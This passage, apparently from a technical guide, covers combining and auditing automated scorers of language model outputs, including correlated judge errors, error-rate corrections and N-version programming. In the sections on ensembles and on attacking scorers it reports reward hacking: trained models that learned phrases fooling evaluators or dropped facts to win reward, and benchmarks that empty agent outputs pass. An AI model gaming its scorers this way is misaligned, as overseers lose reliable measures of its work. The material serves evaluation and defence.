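*Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026) adds a choice between two small judge models, which cost 10% and 20% as much as the strong check. For each output, the system picks one judge and combines the judge's grade with the share of the model's other answers that agree. The weights come from logistic regression, a standard way of learning log-odds weights from labeled cases. The system then applies two thresholds, as before. After each output, it adjusts how often it picks each judge, favoring low cost and scores that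 match the strong check's verdicts.

On MATH, this system solved 73.3% of the problems and used an average of 0.31 strong checks per output. The cheaper judge alone, using the procedure from Kiyani and colleagues, solved 67.8% with 0.37 checks, and the more expensive one solved 69.8% with 0.34. The system also had the highest accuracy and used the fewest strong checks on the other three datasets. However, much of the gain could come from adding agreement as another signal rather than from the choice of judge, because the judges' raw grades on MATH were nearly useless, averaging about 0.83 even for wrong answers. On MATH and on a set of trivia questions, the strong check was GPT-4o acting as a judge, so those results also depend on GPT-4o's mistakes.

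### Finding the weights without labels

Log-odds weights require error rates, which usually take many labeled outputs to measure. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues fitted weights using the true labels for a whole test set, the weighted score beat plain averaging by up to 11.2 points. With labels for only 1% of the data, accuracy fell by about 20% on average. Their system, Weaver, instead infers most of the information it needs to set the weights from how often the scorers agree with one another.

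In the main experiment, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct wrote 100 answers to each question, and Weaver chose one using 33 open reward models and judges. Because the scorers use incompatible scales, Weaver first converts every score into an acceptance or a rejection, with cutoffs set using a labeled 1% of the data.

Weaver then drops scorers that look uninformative. Which ones it drops depends on how hard the questions are, as Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and Chen explain in *Weaver*, a blog post about the system. If more than 80% of the answers are correct, it drops scorers that rarely accept an answer. If fewer than 20% are correct, it drops scorers that accept too often. In between, it drops both kinds.

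The next step estimates each remaining scorer's error rates. Weaver assumes that scorers err independently once it is known whether an answer is correct. Under that assumption, two scorers accept the same answers more often than chance only because both can partly tell correct answers from wrong ones. If x is the share of answers that are correct, the excess is:

P(both accept) − P(A accepts) × P(B accepts) = x(1 − x) × J of A × J of B

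For example, each of the three checks from earlier accepts 34% of all outputs, so two of them would both accept 11.56% by chance. They actually both accept 19.4%, an excess of 7.84 points. Dividing 0.0784 by x(1 − x), which is 0.16, gives 0.49. This is J squared, so each check has a J of 0.7. If the checks differed, the three pairs would give three equations for the three unknown values of J. The overall acceptance rate is the false positive rate plus x × J, so the false positive rate is 0.34 − 0.2 × 0.7, or 20%. This gives the error rates without labeling the outputs one by one. Weaver does the equivalent for all its scorers at once, searching for the error rates that best reproduce the observed acceptances.

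The result depends on knowing x. If the developer assumed that 40% of the outputs were correct instead of 20%, the same pattern of agreement would imply a J of 0.57 and a false negative rate of 32%, when the true false negative rate is 10%. Weaver estimates x from its labeled sample, which can contain as few as five to ten question-and-answer pairs. The independence assumption matters at least as much, because two scorers that make the same errors also agree more often than chance, and the method counts that agreement as evidence of accuracy.

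Finally, Weaver uses the estimated error rates to calculate the probability that each answer is correct, and picks the answer most likely to be correct. The results below are averages over four tests: MATH-500, GPQA Diamond and two sets of questions from MMLU.

| Method of choosing an answer | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Take the first answer | 68.4% |
| Plain average of ten leading reward models | 69.1% |
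| Most common answer | 72.2% |
| Reward model with the best benchmark score | 72.7% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect scorer | 91.9% |

Weaver's 18.6-point lead over the plain average overstates the benefit of the weights, because the average included only ten reward models, while Weaver could draw on all 33 scorers. When both methods used the same scorers, Weaver led by 2.4 to 10.1 points, so the choice of scorers probably accounts for much of the larger gap. Adding scorers also brought diminishing returns, which Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute to shared biases on hard questions.

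On GPQA Diamond, each scorer was right only 43% to 62% of the time, but agreement among them was still informative. According to the blog post, the group's decision was right 91% of the time when at least 20 scorers agreed, but only 48% of the time when they split evenly. A developer can use the level of agreement to decide which cases to send to a person.

Running dozens of large models on every answer takes a lot of computing, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a model with 400 million parameters to predict Weaver's combined score. It kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the computing needed for scoring by 99.97%. They trained it on 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest, so the result is only weak evidence of how it would do on a new subject.

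### Combining different kinds of check

All of Weaver's scorers are language models, which may have learned similar habits from similar data. A rule-based program works differently, so it should be less likely to fail on the same outputs as a language model. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of scorer on 750 answers to mathematics problems that are hard to check. One rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers but rejected 32% of correct ones. The reward model AceMath-7B-RM, at its most lenient cutoff, rejected only 8% of correct answers but accepted 46% of wrong ones. Even at its strictest cutoff it accepted 18% of wrong answers, far above its 2.0% rate on artificially corrupted answers.

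Tao and colleagues found that simply blending the rule's score with the reward model's tended to make training unstable. Their system, HERO, uses the reward model only to rank answers within the groups that the rule has set. It rescales the reward model's scores so that, for example, rejected answers get between −0.05 and 0.05 and accepted answers between 0.95 and 1.05. A rejected answer therefore can't outscore an accepted one, whatever the reward model's original scores were.

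This also gives the model a training signal when the rule rejects every answer in a group, as it often does on hard problems. The ranking may then favor a correct answer that the rule wrongly rejected. But the reward model alone determines the ranking in such a group, so the rule can't correct its errors. The narrow range may not limit these errors either, because the small differences return to full size if the training program divides each score by the group's standard deviation.

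Tao and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 2,000 easily checked problems and tested it on hard-to-check ones, with GPT-4o grading the answers. The model scored 54.6% when trained with the reward model alone, 57.1% with the rule alone and 66.3% with HERO. When the training problems were also hard to check, HERO scored only 2.3 points higher than the rule alone, because the rule rarely accepted anything. Ranking the rejected answers helped more than ranking the accepted ones. On one of the tests, the score was 62.2% with neither ranking, 65.2% with only accepted answers ranked, 68.4% with only rejected answers ranked and 73.2% with both.

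A proof checker can play a similar role when there are no reference answers. In *JURY-RL*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) had a model answer each mathematics problem eight times and took the most common answer as the candidate. Software then translated the problem and the candidate into a formal statement and tried to prove it in Lean. If the proof succeeded, every answer that matched the candidate earned a reward. Checking only one candidate per problem limited the computation needed.

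When the proof attempt failed, the candidate could still be correct, because the error might have been in the translation or the proof search. The system then gave the candidate a reward near zero and held a vote among the remaining answers, ranking them by how often each occurred. Suppose four of the eight answers are 3, two are 7, one is 5 and one is 9. If the system can't prove that 3 is correct, the two 7s get a positive reward, the 5 and the 9 get a negative one, and the 3s get slightly less than zero.

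The table gives averages over nine tests of mathematics, programming and general skills.

| Reward used in training | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 35.56 | 31.53 | 43.90 |
| Majority vote | 32.64 | 30.92 | 41.42 |
| Proof check, no reward if it fails | 33.48 | 30.63 | 43.23 |
| Proof check, majority rewarded if it fails | 28.26 | 30.55 | 34.16 |
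| Proof check with the runner-up fallback | 35.40 | 31.85 | 43.90 |

The full system nearly matched training on true answers, with an average of 35.40 against 35.56. Rewarding the majority answer whether or not the proof succeeds should be the same as plain majority voting, yet their averages differ by 4.4 points for one model and 7.3 for another. Unless the setups differed in some other way, chance variation between training runs is much larger than the gap between the full system and training on true answers. The averages also hide differences between tests. Qwen2.5-7B scored 13.8% on AIME 2024 with the proof check and 18.3% with true answers, and made up the difference mainly on a test of general knowledge.

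Because of errors in translation, only 84.5% of the answers the proof check accepted were correct, though a language model judge did worse, at 75.9%. The proof check accepted 88.0% of correct answers, while the judge accepted 96.1%. The proof check was apparently still accurate enough to use as a gate, especially with a fallback for the answers it couldn't prove.

A much weaker check can still help if it doesn't decide the result alone. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao and colleagues used a software tool to check a model's answers before taking a vote among them. Gupta and Joshi report that only 25% to 39% of the answers the tool accepted were correct. Even so, giving the accepted answers extra weight in the vote beat ordinary majority-vote training on all 15 combinations of model and test. Discarding the answers that failed the check made results worse.

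For example, suppose 30 of 64 answers are correct and 10 share the same mistake, and the check accepts only three answers, all with that mistake. Discarding the rejected answers leaves only the mistake. If each accepted answer counts as three votes instead, the correct answer still wins by 30 votes to 16. When the vote is closer, the extra weight can tip it towards the correct answer if the check accepts correct answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. A check with 25% precision meets this condition if fewer than 25% of the answers were correct to begin with.

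In training Beam, Reflection AI used a language model in the opposite role, to veto patches that a program had accepted. Each submitted patch first had to pass tests in a separate environment. If it passed, the model read the code and the tests for signs of reward hacking. If the model concluded that the patch was a successful hack, the reward was zero.

The judge can only take rewards away, so a patch that fools it still has to pass the tests. It also only needs to review patches that passed, which saves compute. If 190 good and 80 bad patches pass, for example, and the judge catches 70% of the bad ones while wrongly rejecting 5% of the good ones, precision rises from 70% to 88%. But the judge can't restore the reward for a good patch that the tests wrongly rejected. Reflection AI tried to address this before training by having agents look for tasks whose tests enforced requirements that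 the description didn't support. Where practical, the agents wrote an alternative solution that fit the description and ran the tests to see if it passed.

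## Testing whether the signals fail independently

Voting rules and log-odds weights lose much of their value when several scorers accept the same bad outputs, and the developer cannot tell from the combined score that this has happened.

### One blind spot in three checks

Take the same three checks as before, each with a 20% false positive rate and a 10% false negative rate. Suppose now that all three accept the same 10% of bad outputs, perhaps because those outputs are long and confidently written. On the other 90% the checks err independently, and each accepts one bad output in nine, so each check's overall false positive rate is still 20%. The chance that all three accept a bad output is then:

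0.10 + 0.90 × (1/9)³ = 0.101

| | Independent errors | Shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate if all three must accept | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| False positive rate if at least two must accept | 10.4% | 13.1% |
| J if all three must accept | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| J if at least two must accept | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Share of unanimously accepted outputs that are correct | 96% | 64% |

The last row assumes that one output in five is correct. The blind spot hurts the unanimous rule most, lowering its J below the 0.70 of a single check. The majority rule loses little. Adding more checks with the same blind spot can't bring the unanimous rule's false positive rate below 10%, but it does make the rule reject more good outputs. If the false negatives stayed independent, only 35% of good outputs would pass ten such checks.

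Each check's own error rates look the same in both columns, so a developer has to compare errors in pairs. The usual measure is the correlation φ. For two checks that accept bad outputs at rates a and b, it is

φ = (share of bad outputs that both accept − ab) / √(a(1 − a) · b(1 − b))

If the two checks failed independently, 4% of bad outputs would pass both. With the blind spot, 11.1% pass both, so the correlation between their errors (φ) is (0.111 − 0.04) / 0.16, or about 0.44.

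A formula from survey sampling turns this correlation into an effective number of votes, the number of independent scorers whose average would be as noisy as that of the k correlated ones:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here φ is the average correlation over all pairs of checks. The three checks are equivalent to 1.6 independent votes, and adding more checks with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1/φ, or 2.25. The formula describes the noise in an average, so it doesn't predict the accuracy of any particular voting rule.

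### The same hope in software engineering

Engineers once hoped to make critical software reliable by having separate teams write the same program and letting the versions vote. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this idea. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million random inputs.

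Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a 2026 blog post. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one version. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when the computer rounds. Others forgot one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. The specification was clear on these points, and the shared faults the researchers had examined all appeared in programs from both universities, so a common teacher can't explain them. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They also suggest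 that testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. If so, screening scorers on easy examples could also leave the mistakes they share.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with programs written by AI agents. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that agents from five vendors wrote 23 versions in each of three programming languages.

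| Programs | Expected inputs with two or more failures | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Students, Pascal | 127 | 1,255 |
| Agents, Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| Agents, Python | 57 | 424 |
| Agents, Rust | 6 | 424 |

The actual counts for the agents are nearly identical across the languages, which suggests that the mistakes came from how the agents understood the problem, not from the code they wrote. A developer who asks several agents to write test suites from one task description can expect their mistakes to overlap in the same way. Both experiments show that voting can be far less reliable than independence predicts, but they don't show that it is useless.

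### Nine judges worth two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the overlap among language models acting as judges. The nine judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, they decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labeled each pair, and their majority label counted as correct.

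The nine judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Five judges were already equivalent to about 2.0, and at that correlation even an unlimited panel would reach only 2.6. Kohli simulated judges with the same error rates but independent errors, and their majority was right about 94% of the time. The real panel was right 72.0% of the time, barely more often than its best judge, at 71.8%. On two similar sets of questions and a test of pairwise preference, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points.

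All nine judges gave the same label to 319 pairs, and that label was wrong for 29 of them, or 9.1%. Kohli calculates that if the judges' errors were independent, unanimous verdicts would be wrong about 0.02% of the time. A cascade that sent only the disagreements to a person would have missed all 29 errors.

The obvious remedies did little. Rewording the prompt, reordering the labels or making the judges' sampling more random left the panel worth between 2.15 and 2.18 votes. Asking the judges to reason first lowered this to 1.94. Judges from the same company were only slightly more correlated than judges from different ones, and the most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60, came from different companies. Keeping only the best judge from each family left a panel of seven worth 1.93 votes. Weighting votes by judge accuracy raised the panel's accuracy by 0.2 points.

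Many of these sentence pairs may have no clear answer, because Kohli deliberately included pairs on which people disagreed. A judge could therefore count as wrong for siding with a large minority. Even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, though, the panel was worth only 2.67 votes.

A panel can still be useful to a developer who doesn't know which judge is best. The nine judges averaged 67.5%, so the panel's majority vote scored 4.5 points higher than a randomly picked judge would on average. Kohli notes that earlier work favoring panels compared them with the average judge, and that finding the best judge requires labels.

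Weaver's large gains from combining 33 scorers are compatible with these results for similar reasons. Weaver beat the single reward model with the best benchmark score, whereas Kohli's panel had to beat the judge that did best on the test itself. Weaver's scorers also varied far more in quality than Kohli's judges, whose error rates ranged only from 28% to 36%, so selecting and weighting them could help more. Weaver also chose among answers to the same question. If every scorer overrates all the answers to a question by the same amount, the scorers' errors are correlated but the ranking of those answers doesn't change.

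### Better models share more mistakes

Models' errors also overlap on tasks other than judging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another, with more options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

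Agreeing on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict is only weak evidence that models share failures, because question writers include wrong options that would also tempt people. The differences between models are more informative. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often when wrong, but so did pairs of accurate models that shared neither. Replacing a panel's weaker models with better ones may therefore make the panel more accurate but its errors less independent.

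Kim and colleagues used one model as a judge, grading other models against its answers. The judge scored weaker models too high because it accepted wrong answers that it shared with them, and scored stronger models too low because it rejected their correct answers to questions it had got wrong.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even higher overlap on legal questions: models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions had a correct answer from at least one model.

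### Why pairs aren't enough

The average correlation doesn't determine how often every scorer fails at once. If three checks have false positive rates of 20% and pairwise correlations of 0.44, anywhere from 2.2% to 11.1% of bad outputs could get past all three, depending on how much the errors shared by each pair overlap. Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that this ambiguity exists for any group of three or more, and recommends measuring the joint failure rate directly. When every model gets a question wrong, a vote or any other rule that picks one of their answers will also be wrong.

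Chen tested 67 models on 330 problems from MATH-500. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%, while a standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between models predicted 2.1%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could lie between 3.0% and 8.1%, and some of the 17 may have faulty reference answers. The prediction matched the measurement for two models, but the gap grew as Chen added more. A shared blind spot produces this pattern, because each added model makes it less likely that all of them fail independently on the same problem, while the blind spot stays the same size.

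The question format also affects how often models fail together. In one set of multiple-choice science questions, every question was answered correctly by at least one model. When Chen removed the options from 79 of them, all the models failed on 10. This is partly because a large group of models guessing among four options will usually include one that guesses right. Verdicts have only two options, so a low joint failure rate among judges can also reflect lucky guesses. Adding a judge that tossed a coin would halve the share of bad outputs that the whole panel accepts, but also the share of good ones.

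Combining different models helps when they are about equally good. Chen compared three different models of similar accuracy with three samples from the best of them. Errors had a correlation of 0.42 across the different models and 0.80 across the samples, and the mixed group was 2.7 points more accurate on average. But across all 455 trios from a pool of 15 unequal models, majority voting did worse on average than the trio's best member, by 10 points on the harder questions. Adding a weak scorer can therefore make a majority vote worse even if it makes different errors.

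### What a panel's own scores can't show

It would be convenient to find shared errors by looking for outputs on which the judges disagree. Afrin and Shihab show why this fails. In the simplest version of their model, a judge's score is the output's true quality plus an error that all the judges share and an error of its own. If J here stands for the number of judges, not the Youden index, then

- variance of the average score's error = shared variance + own variance / J
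- expected disagreement = own variance × (J − 1) / J

Averaging judges' scores reduces only their individual errors, not the errors they share, and disagreement between judges measures only the individual errors. Suppose a panel of four judges has a shared error variance of 4 and an individual error variance of 0.25. The panel's average has an error variance of 4.06, but its disagreement, measured as the average variance of the scores around the panel's mean, is only 0.19. A second panel of four has no shared error and an individual error variance of 4, so its average has an error variance of 1 and its disagreement is 3. Someone who treated agreement as a sign of reliability would choose the first panel, even though its average is typically off by twice as much.

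No comparison of the judges' scores can, by itself, distinguish an error they all share from a real difference in quality. Suppose every judge gives long answers an extra point. The scores would be the same if long answers really were one point better and the judges had made no error. Afrin and Shihab prove that any error common to all the judges can be relabeled as quality without changing the scores. Separating the two requires either an additional assumption or an anchor, which is evidence of quality from outside the panel.

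Searching for high scores makes the shared error more costly. When best-of-n selection uses the panel's average score, the winning candidate has probably benefited from a favorable error. When large errors are no more common than in a normal distribution, and leaving aside any error that affects all answers to the prompt equally, the expected overstatement is at most

√(2v ln n)

where n is the number of candidates and v is the variance of the average score's error. If v is 1, the limit is 1.7 points for 4 candidates, 2.4 for 16 and 3.3 for 256. This growth is slow, but adding judges can't stop it, because v never falls below the shared variance. The chosen candidate can also be worse than the best one available, by up to twice the same amount on average.

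If a developer measures the judges' errors against a single imperfect reference, or anchor, every mistake in the anchor looks like an error that all the judges share. Afrin and Shihab propose using two anchors whose errors are unrelated and keeping only the error pattern that appears against both. They recommend anchors that work in different ways, such as an exact check and a separate judge. When they tried two language models from different families as anchors, the models' scores correlated at 0.42 on grade-school mathematics but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. The judges' apparent errors on the open-ended prompts would therefore depend heavily on which model was used as the anchor.

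### Ensembles that a model learned to fool

Training puts far more pressure on a panel than choosing among a few candidates does. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues ran an early test with ensembles, or groups of reward models. They trained five copies of a language model from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and turned each copy into five reward models using the same preference data.

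The 25 reward models of each size were almost equally accurate on ordinary preference data, but their scores differed on the outputs of a model trained to score well on one of them. Averaging the scores of five reward models therefore helped, especially if the five were built from different base models. In one test, reward models chose the best of several summaries, and a larger reward model compared the chosen summary with an ordinary one. The chosen summary won 85.3% of the time with one reward model, 87.3% with five built from the same base model and 90% with five built from different ones.

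Even the more varied ensembles shared errors. After training for helpfulness, about half of the model's answers were lists, compared with about 8% of those in the preference data. In one task, summaries doubled in length, and in another, which rewarded factual accuracy, the model learned to leave out numbers. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) correspondingly shows theoretically that training on an ensemble with a shared bias leads to the model that is best according to the biased average.

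*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) used more varied evaluators and reported a worse outcome. Its method, RLME, prompts a language model to judge whether an answer is correct and uses the probability of "Yes" as the reward. Training a small Qwen model this way on grade-school mathematics problems raised its accuracy from about 30% to over 90% without reference answers. When training continued, the reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed, because the model had learned to produce outputs that repeated its answer and stated that no other conclusion was possible.

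The researchers then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the model itself and three models from other developers. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy collapsed again because the model found phrases that earned high rewards from most of the evaluators.

Giving a single evaluator some true answers worked much better than adding three evaluators, which had not prevented a collapse. Rentschler and Roberts showed the single evaluator the true answers for a small share of the problems. Accuracy stayed stable when that share was 10% and declined only slightly when it was 1%. They tested one model on one set of easy problems, so these percentages may not carry over to other tasks.

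### Modeling the shared error

Some researchers are more hopeful about correcting shared errors without labels. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) treats each judge's score as a mixture of quality and hidden influences such as length. It looks for patterns in how the judges' scores vary together, estimates which pattern represents quality, and weights the judges accordingly.

On all six datasets with numerical scores, CARE came closer to the human ratings than simple averaging, majority voting and two more complex methods. It reduced error by up to 26.8% relative to majority voting, although on that dataset the reduction relative to simple averaging was 9%. CARE also had the highest accuracy on five of six datasets with yes-or-no or preference labels. However, it comes in two versions, and the wrong one can be less accurate than simple averaging. On one preference dataset, one version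 was right 69.5% of the time, the other 54.3% and simple averaging 63.4%.

CARE is consistent with Afrin and Shihab's proof because it adds an assumption, that the strongest pattern shared by the judges is quality. If the judges responded more strongly to length than to quality, CARE would treat length as quality. When this assumption is doubtful, the CARE paper suggests using a small set of human ratings, again an outside anchor, to identify the right pattern.

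With majority voting, the judges accepted a deliberately empty answer, consisting only of the words "Thought process:", 67% of the time. CARE reduced this to zero, but for the single word "Solution" it reduced the rate only from 56% to 37%. In Afrin and Shihab's small test on mathematics problems, CARE was no better than a plain average at choosing answers. CARE is therefore worth trying on an existing panel, as long as the developer has some labels to test it with.

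### Measuring the overlap and reducing it

The developer should first label a sample of outputs as good or bad, using the most reliable method available, and record every scorer's verdict on each output. If a scorer gives grades, the developer should turn them into verdicts using the cutoff they plan to use in practice.

The developer needs to calculate φ separately for good and bad outputs. Suppose two judges never reject a good output, and each independently accepts 40% of bad ones. If half of the outputs are good and the developer pools them all, each judge errs on 20% of the outputs and both err on 8%, which gives a φ of 0.25. Among the bad outputs alone φ is zero, so the judges look correlated only because all of their errors are on bad outputs.

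Next, the developer can calculate φ for every pair of scorers and count the outputs on which all the scorers fail. In a sample of 400 bad outputs, the three checks from the start of the section would each accept about 80. All three would accept about 3 of the 400 if they failed independently, and about 40 if they had the shared blind spot. A count of zero doesn't rule out shared failures, because even if all the scorers failed together on 1% of bad outputs, a sample of 300 would contain no such cases about one time in twenty.

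Reading the outputs that fooled every scorer often suggests what kind of check to add. If three judges all pass sales memos with the wrong total, it's probably because none of them has the spreadsheet. A fourth judge without it would pass those memos too, but a program that recalculates the total would catch the error. The table shows how different additions change the results in the example, assuming that the different kind of check has the same error rates as the others and errs independently of them.

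| Checks that must all accept | Bad outputs accepted | Good outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Three with the shared blind spot | 10.1% | 73% |
| Four with the shared blind spot | 10.0% | 66% |
| Three with it and one of a different kind | 2.0% | 66% |
| One with it and one of a different kind | 4.0% | 81% |

Two checks of different kinds accept fewer bad outputs and more good ones than three of the same kind. It therefore makes sense to combine different kinds of checks before adding more judge models. These include running the output, comparing it with a reference, asking a judge model, and having a person review a sample. When the task allows no other kind of check, a second judge from another company is useful, though Kohli's results suggest it will add less than an independent second check would.

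Different mechanisms can still share a source of error. If one agent misreads an ambiguous description and writes both the tests and the reference solution from it, a program with the same misreading will pass the tests and match the solution. Gupta and Joshi's finding that a checker's errors depend on what it tests and who built it also applies here, so each new check should come from a different author where possible, and its errors should go in the same table as those of the other checks.

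The sample should also include outputs that the combined score rates highly, such as best-of-n winners or outputs from partway through training. Eisenstein and colleagues' preference data contained few lists, so a sample drawn only from it would have shown little sign that every reward model in the ensemble favored lists.

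## Auditing a scorer before relying on it

An audit can begin with the labeled sample used to find errors that scorers share, because it also shows how often each scorer errs. The developer then uses these error rates to correct the reported pass rate, tries to get bad outputs past the scorer, and adds test cases that a system can pass only by cheating.

### Labeling good and bad outputs

The sample should come from the model the scorer will judge. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that worked without reference answers. The share of wrong answers it caught fell from 68% to 17% as the answering model got stronger. It also rejected 49.0% of correct answers on the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% on the easiest quarter, so the sample needs to cover the full range of difficulty.

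People should label each output without seeing the scorer's verdict. The developer then counts how many bad outputs the scorer accepted and, separately, how many good ones it rejected. If the scorer accepts none of 200 bad outputs, the developer can be 95% confident that its false positive rate is below about 1.5%, because a scorer with that rate would have only about a 5% chance of accepting none. When the scorer accepts none, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of bad outputs, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 of them. If the scorer accepts 20 of the 200, the estimated rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 15%.

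Finding 200 bad outputs requires labeling about 250 outputs if 20% are correct, but 4,000 if 95% are. Adding mistakes to good outputs takes less work, but it can make the scorer look better than it is, because artificial mistakes may be easier to spot than a model's own.

Several outputs for one prompt tell you less about a scorer's false-positive rate than the same number from different prompts. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight answers to the same question. If false positives cluster as strongly, 200 bad outputs from 25 prompts carry as much information as about 42 independent ones, and if the scorer accepts none of them, that shows only that its false-positive rate is below about 7%. It is better to label one output per prompt.

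Labeling mistakes also matter when error rates are low. If 4 of the 200 outputs labeled bad are good, a perfect scorer will accept them and appear to have a 2% false positive rate. A second person should review every output where the scorer and the label disagree, and some where they agree.

### Correcting the reported pass rate

The reported pass rate equals the false positive rate plus J times the true pass rate. Rearranging this gives a correction:

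true pass rate = (reported pass rate − false positive rate) / J

For the verifier that reported 27% with error rates of 10% and 5%, this gives (0.27 − 0.10) / 0.85, or 20%. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for disease screening, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* applies it to model judges. The formula still works if the labeled sample and the test set have different mixes of good and bad outputs, as long as the scorer's error rates are the same in both.

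The corrected rate is uncertain because the error rates are estimates too. Its variance is approximately

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − x)² · a(1 − a)/m₀ + x² · b(1 − b)/m₁ ] / J²

Here p is the pass rate reported on n outputs, x is the corrected rate, a is the false positive rate measured on m₀ bad outputs, and b is the false negative rate measured on m₁ good ones. With 1,000 scored outputs and labels on 200 bad outputs and 200 good ones, the corrected rate is 20% plus or minus 5.1 points. The labels on bad outputs account for 58% of the variance and those on good outputs for 2%. Labeling 340 bad outputs and 60 good ones instead would narrow the margin to 4.6 points. The paper suggests labeling about ten of each first, then using the results to decide how to divide the remaining labels.

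Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

The correction divides by J, so it becomes unstable when J is small, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) requires J to be nonzero. With the same number of labels, lowering J from 0.85 to 0.3 makes the standard error at least 2.8 times as large.

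Correcting a model's score with error rates measured on another model can increase the error. In Fiedler's biology test, the judge's J was far lower for one model than for the other. The first model was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with a single set of error rates put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. With separate error rates for each model, the interval no longer excluded zero, but it ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

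Fiedler got better results from PPI++, which starts with the share of labeled outputs that are correct and adjusts it using the judge's verdicts. Suppose 22% of a random labeled sample is correct, and the judge accepts 30% of that sample but 27% of all outputs. The sample probably has a slightly larger share of correct outputs than the full set, so PPI++ lowers the estimate. With the example's error rates, the best adjustment is to subtract about 0.69 times the 3-point difference, which gives 19.9%. In the biology test, PPI++ correctly put the better model ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true gap. When a judge is this poor, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than looking for the formula that gives the most favorable result.

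### How many labels a judge can save

A developer who has labeled 400 random outputs could ignore the judge and report the share that are correct. At a true rate of 20%, the margin would be 3.9 points, narrower than the 5.1 points above. A judge is therefore worth using for measurement only if its verdicts add enough information to the labels.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, calculated a limit on how much a judge can add to a random labeled sample. No unbiased method can make the sample worth more than 1/(1 − ρ²) times its size, however many extra verdicts the judge gives, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. In the running example ρ² is 0.59, so 400 labels combined with the judge's verdicts are worth at most about 970 labels.

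The paper's main result concerns judges that are no more capable than the model they grade. If a judge agrees with the true labels at least half the time, but no more often than the model is right, ρ² is at most 0.5, so the judge can at best halve the number of labels needed. It often saves much less. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and a judge accepts 93% of its correct answers and rejects 60% of its wrong ones. The judge agrees with the true labels almost 90% of the time, but using it only reduces the number of labels needed from 400 to about 306.

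On the knowledge test MMLU, the gain stayed below a factor of two except when the strongest judges graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B, and on MT-Bench it stayed below two for every model. This limit doesn't apply when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. For example, a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could raise the gain to up to a factor of four.

A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee a correct ranking either. Suppose a judge grades 100 yes-or-no questions by comparing each answer with its own, and 80 of its answers are right. Models A and B both get those 80 right, and of the other 20, A gets 5 right and B gets 15. On those 20 questions the judge marks right answers wrong and wrong answers right, so A scores 95% and B scores 85%, although their true scores are 85% and 95%.

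### Attacking the scorer

A labeled sample contains only the kinds of mistakes the model already makes. To test the scorer on other kinds, the developer has to submit bad outputs deliberately, starting with one where no work was done.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent that returned nothing scored 38% on the airline tasks of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, beating an agent based on GPT-4o. Some of the tasks were deliberately impossible, such as changing a nonrefundable ticket, and the benchmark counted an empty response as success for those tasks. By contrast, *MultiVerse* (2026) reports that an agent that sent one fixed reply and used no tools passed none of its 397 validation tasks.

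The table lists other simple attacks, some of them adapted from the checklist that Zhu and colleagues compiled.

| Output to submit | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The untouched starting files | Credit for work the agent didn't do |
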